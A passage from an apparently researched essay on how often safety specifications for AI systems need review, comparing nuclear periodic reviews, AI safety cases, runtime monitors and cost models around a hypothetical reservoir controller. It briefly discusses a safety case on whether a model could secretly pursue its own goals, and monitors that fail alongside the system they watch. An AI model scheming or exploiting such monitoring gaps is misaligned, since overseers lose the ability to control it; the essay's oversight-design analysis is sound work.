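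Zietsman also claims that no current AI governance instrument contains such a declaration, which is too sweeping if it covers company frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's promise to update its framework at least yearly, and sooner if the company has reason to think the framework has become inadequate.

### Ten-year reviews of nuclear plants

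Nuclear operators commonly use both scheduled and event-triggered reviews. They review operations routinely and hold special reviews after major events. In many countries they also reassess the whole plant about every ten years, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends. The IAEA's draft guide, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, keeps this typical interval from its *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013).

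According to the draft, ten years is long enough to make a full reassessment worthwhile, because in that time safety standards and scientific knowledge may change, equipment ages, staff leave, and accidents elsewhere provide new lessons. Small modifications can also add up to a danger that no individual check revealed. With a longer interval between reviews, important problems might go unnoticed for longer, and the operator could lose the people who remember the previous one.

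A full safety review of a nuclear plant, done every ten years, covers 14 subjects, from ageing equipment to emergency planning, and then assesses how the findings interact. The IAEA says the review should take no more than three years, and normally less after the first one. In the same proportion, a yearly review of an AI specification would have to be finished in less than four months.

The guide also accepts the approach of some countries that deal with problems and new standards as they arise, which spreads improvements out instead of creating a large programme of work every ten years. The United States does this, according to the Electric Power Research Institute's page *Periodic Safety Reviews (PSRs)*. The US nuclear regulator compared the two approaches and concluded that its own met the same goals. However, it was judging its own system, and American reactors still need a new decision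 when their licences end.

A nuclear plant changes more slowly than an AI model, so the ten-year figure is a poor guide for AI. The reason for a full review is more relevant, because ten small updates to the reservoir's AI might each pass the company's checks yet together leave it behaving very differently from the system the parties had in mind.

### Safety cases that need upkeep

A safety case for an AI system can set out its own conditions for renewal. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one with buffers for a year's expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, and for further training that uses over 10% of the computation of the original training. Once the system passes those buffers, its developer must prepare a new safety case. Because the limit is on capability, the first buffer would last only six months if progress were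 twice as fast as expected.

Developers may not say how long their arguments hold. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The argument relied partly on the model's limited awareness of its situation. Barrett and colleagues point out that this awareness also makes a product more useful, so the developer is working to increase some of the abilities that would undermine its safety case. They recommend that reviewers ask for a justified period of validity, and that the case specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

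Safety engineers have long complained about safety cases that are filed away after approval. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that research on safety cases for AI alignment has also neglected maintenance after release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests linking each claim to dated evidence and to indicators with alert thresholds, so that engineers can see which claims a new model version or tool has affected.

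Zacchi (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, turns such indicators into a confidence score that is updated as the system runs. The score rises slowly while the system stays within its thresholds and drops immediately after a violation. Zacchi demonstrated the method only in a simulation of software that detects construction cones. The parties to a specification could use a similar score to trigger an early review, but they would have to agree beforehand how low it must fall.

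### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

Because a proof of safety depends on its world model, evidence that the model is wrong is an obvious reason to bring the review forward. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes monitors that check whether a physical system still behaves as its model assumes, allowing for inaccurate sensors and actuators. If the system deviates from the model, a fallback controller takes over. The paper stresses that the monitoring condition needs its own proof, because otherwise a reassuring reading doesn't guarantee safety.

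Monitoring every assumption with one test is hard, so *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) divides the assumptions into parts that engineers can observe separately. For the reservoir, one monitor could measure inflow, another could check how much water the gates release, and a third could compare two water gauges. The paper also gives conditions under which an alarm is strong evidence of danger. The assumptions must be enough for the proof to succeed, and failures of both the model and the assumptions must be closely linked to failures of safety. If those links hold to within an error of *e*₁ for the model and *e*₂ for the assumptions, the chance that the system is safe when the assumptions fail is at most *e*₁ + *e*₂.

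Overcautious assumptions produce more harmless alarms. A day with 9 units of inflow exceeds the assumed limit of 8 but threatens nobody if the reservoir is at 70. The parties should still meet, because the proof depends on a limit that has turned out to be wrong. They could also set the trigger at 7 units to have a chance to meet before the proof fails.

A monitor can fail together with the system it watches. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns about shared sensors, clocks and internal representations. If the AI and its monitor both read a gauge that has stuck at 90, neither will detect a rising lake. The run-time checks in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) include whether observations are up to date, whether the model applies and whether the backup could still work. A gauge that reports exactly 90 for a week should trigger an inspection.

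### Is a yearly review too slow for AI?

Recent progress suggests that a year is too long for some specifications. In April 2026 an AI model beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. By 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models had no safeguards, faced no active defenders and had some extra access because of a setup error. Even so, a specification from April that assumed AI could not break into a well-protected network would have needed review within eight months.

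Broader measures are also rising quickly. The research group Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its AI capabilities index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, according to *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by 5 points, a gain that would have taken more than four months at the earlier pace.

A general score can't show whether a particular specification is out of date. When a laboratory releases a new AI model, the reservoir's controller doesn't become more capable, but the dam may become easier to attack. The world model can therefore go out of date even if the company never changes its software.

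Review should also be more frequent when the stakes are higher. Barrett and colleagues count a loss of more than $1 billion as severe harm. Suppose a review costs $125,000, the specification goes stale about once a year, and a stale specification adds a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a $1 billion loss. The best interval between reviews is then roughly half a year. If the loss were ten times more likely, the best interval would be about a third as long. These figures are only illustrative.

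Reviewers might struggle to keep up with a quarterly schedule. Barrett and colleagues had six people, each working about one day a week for three months, and completed only one round of comments. At that pace, the same team would have to start each review as soon as it finished the last. Six people working full time could in principle do the same four person-months of work in about three weeks, but the developer would still need time to respond.

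Reviewers' skills and access to developers' information may limit frequent reviews more than the number of reviewers does. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks in May 2025. At four person-months per review, reviewing each company every quarter would take 192 person-months a year, or 16 people working full time. Barrett and colleagues spent part of their time reconstructing risk analyses and system descriptions that the developer had not published, so better documents would shorten the work.

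The parties could also run quick checks for important changes between full reviews. If a check costs a sixteenth as much as a full review and detects problems equally well, the cost model supports checking every six weeks. Quick checks would probably miss some problems, so the parties would still need full reviews, though less often than the checks.

### Using a date and triggers together

The earlier example shows how much the combination can save. Suppose triggers immediately reveal three quarters of the changes that make the reservoir's specification stale, and every triggered review examines the whole specification. The other figures are unchanged, with *r* = 0.5.

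| Arrangement | Approximate yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Review every six months, no triggers | 4 |
| Triggers, no fixed date | 4.4 |
| Triggers and a yearly review | 2.4 |

Without a review date, a hidden problem lasts until a visible event happens to bring the parties together, which takes two years and eight months on average. With triggers, scheduled reviews need to catch only a quarter of the changes, so they can be twice as far apart. False alarms reduce this benefit. If each one led to a full review, about 1.6 a year would make scheduled reviews with triggers no better than six-monthly reviews without them. Doing a quick check first would avoid most of that loss.

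A fixed review date also protects each party if another hides a reason for an earlier review. The company, for example, may be the first to know that a trigger has occurred and may prefer not to report it. The regulator and the residents should therefore be able to call a review themselves, and an independent engineer should receive the monitors' readings directly. A narrow review of one event should not postpone the scheduled review, or the company could use a series of small reviews to put off a full reassessment.

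The parties could start with short intervals and lengthen them as they gain experience, as Aarne and Petrie suggest for rules on AI chips. But they should be slow to do so. A specification that goes stale once every two years on average has a 61% chance of getting through a year without a problem, while one that goes stale once every eight years has an 88% chance. Two six-monthly reviews that find no problems are therefore weak evidence that yearly reviews would be enough.
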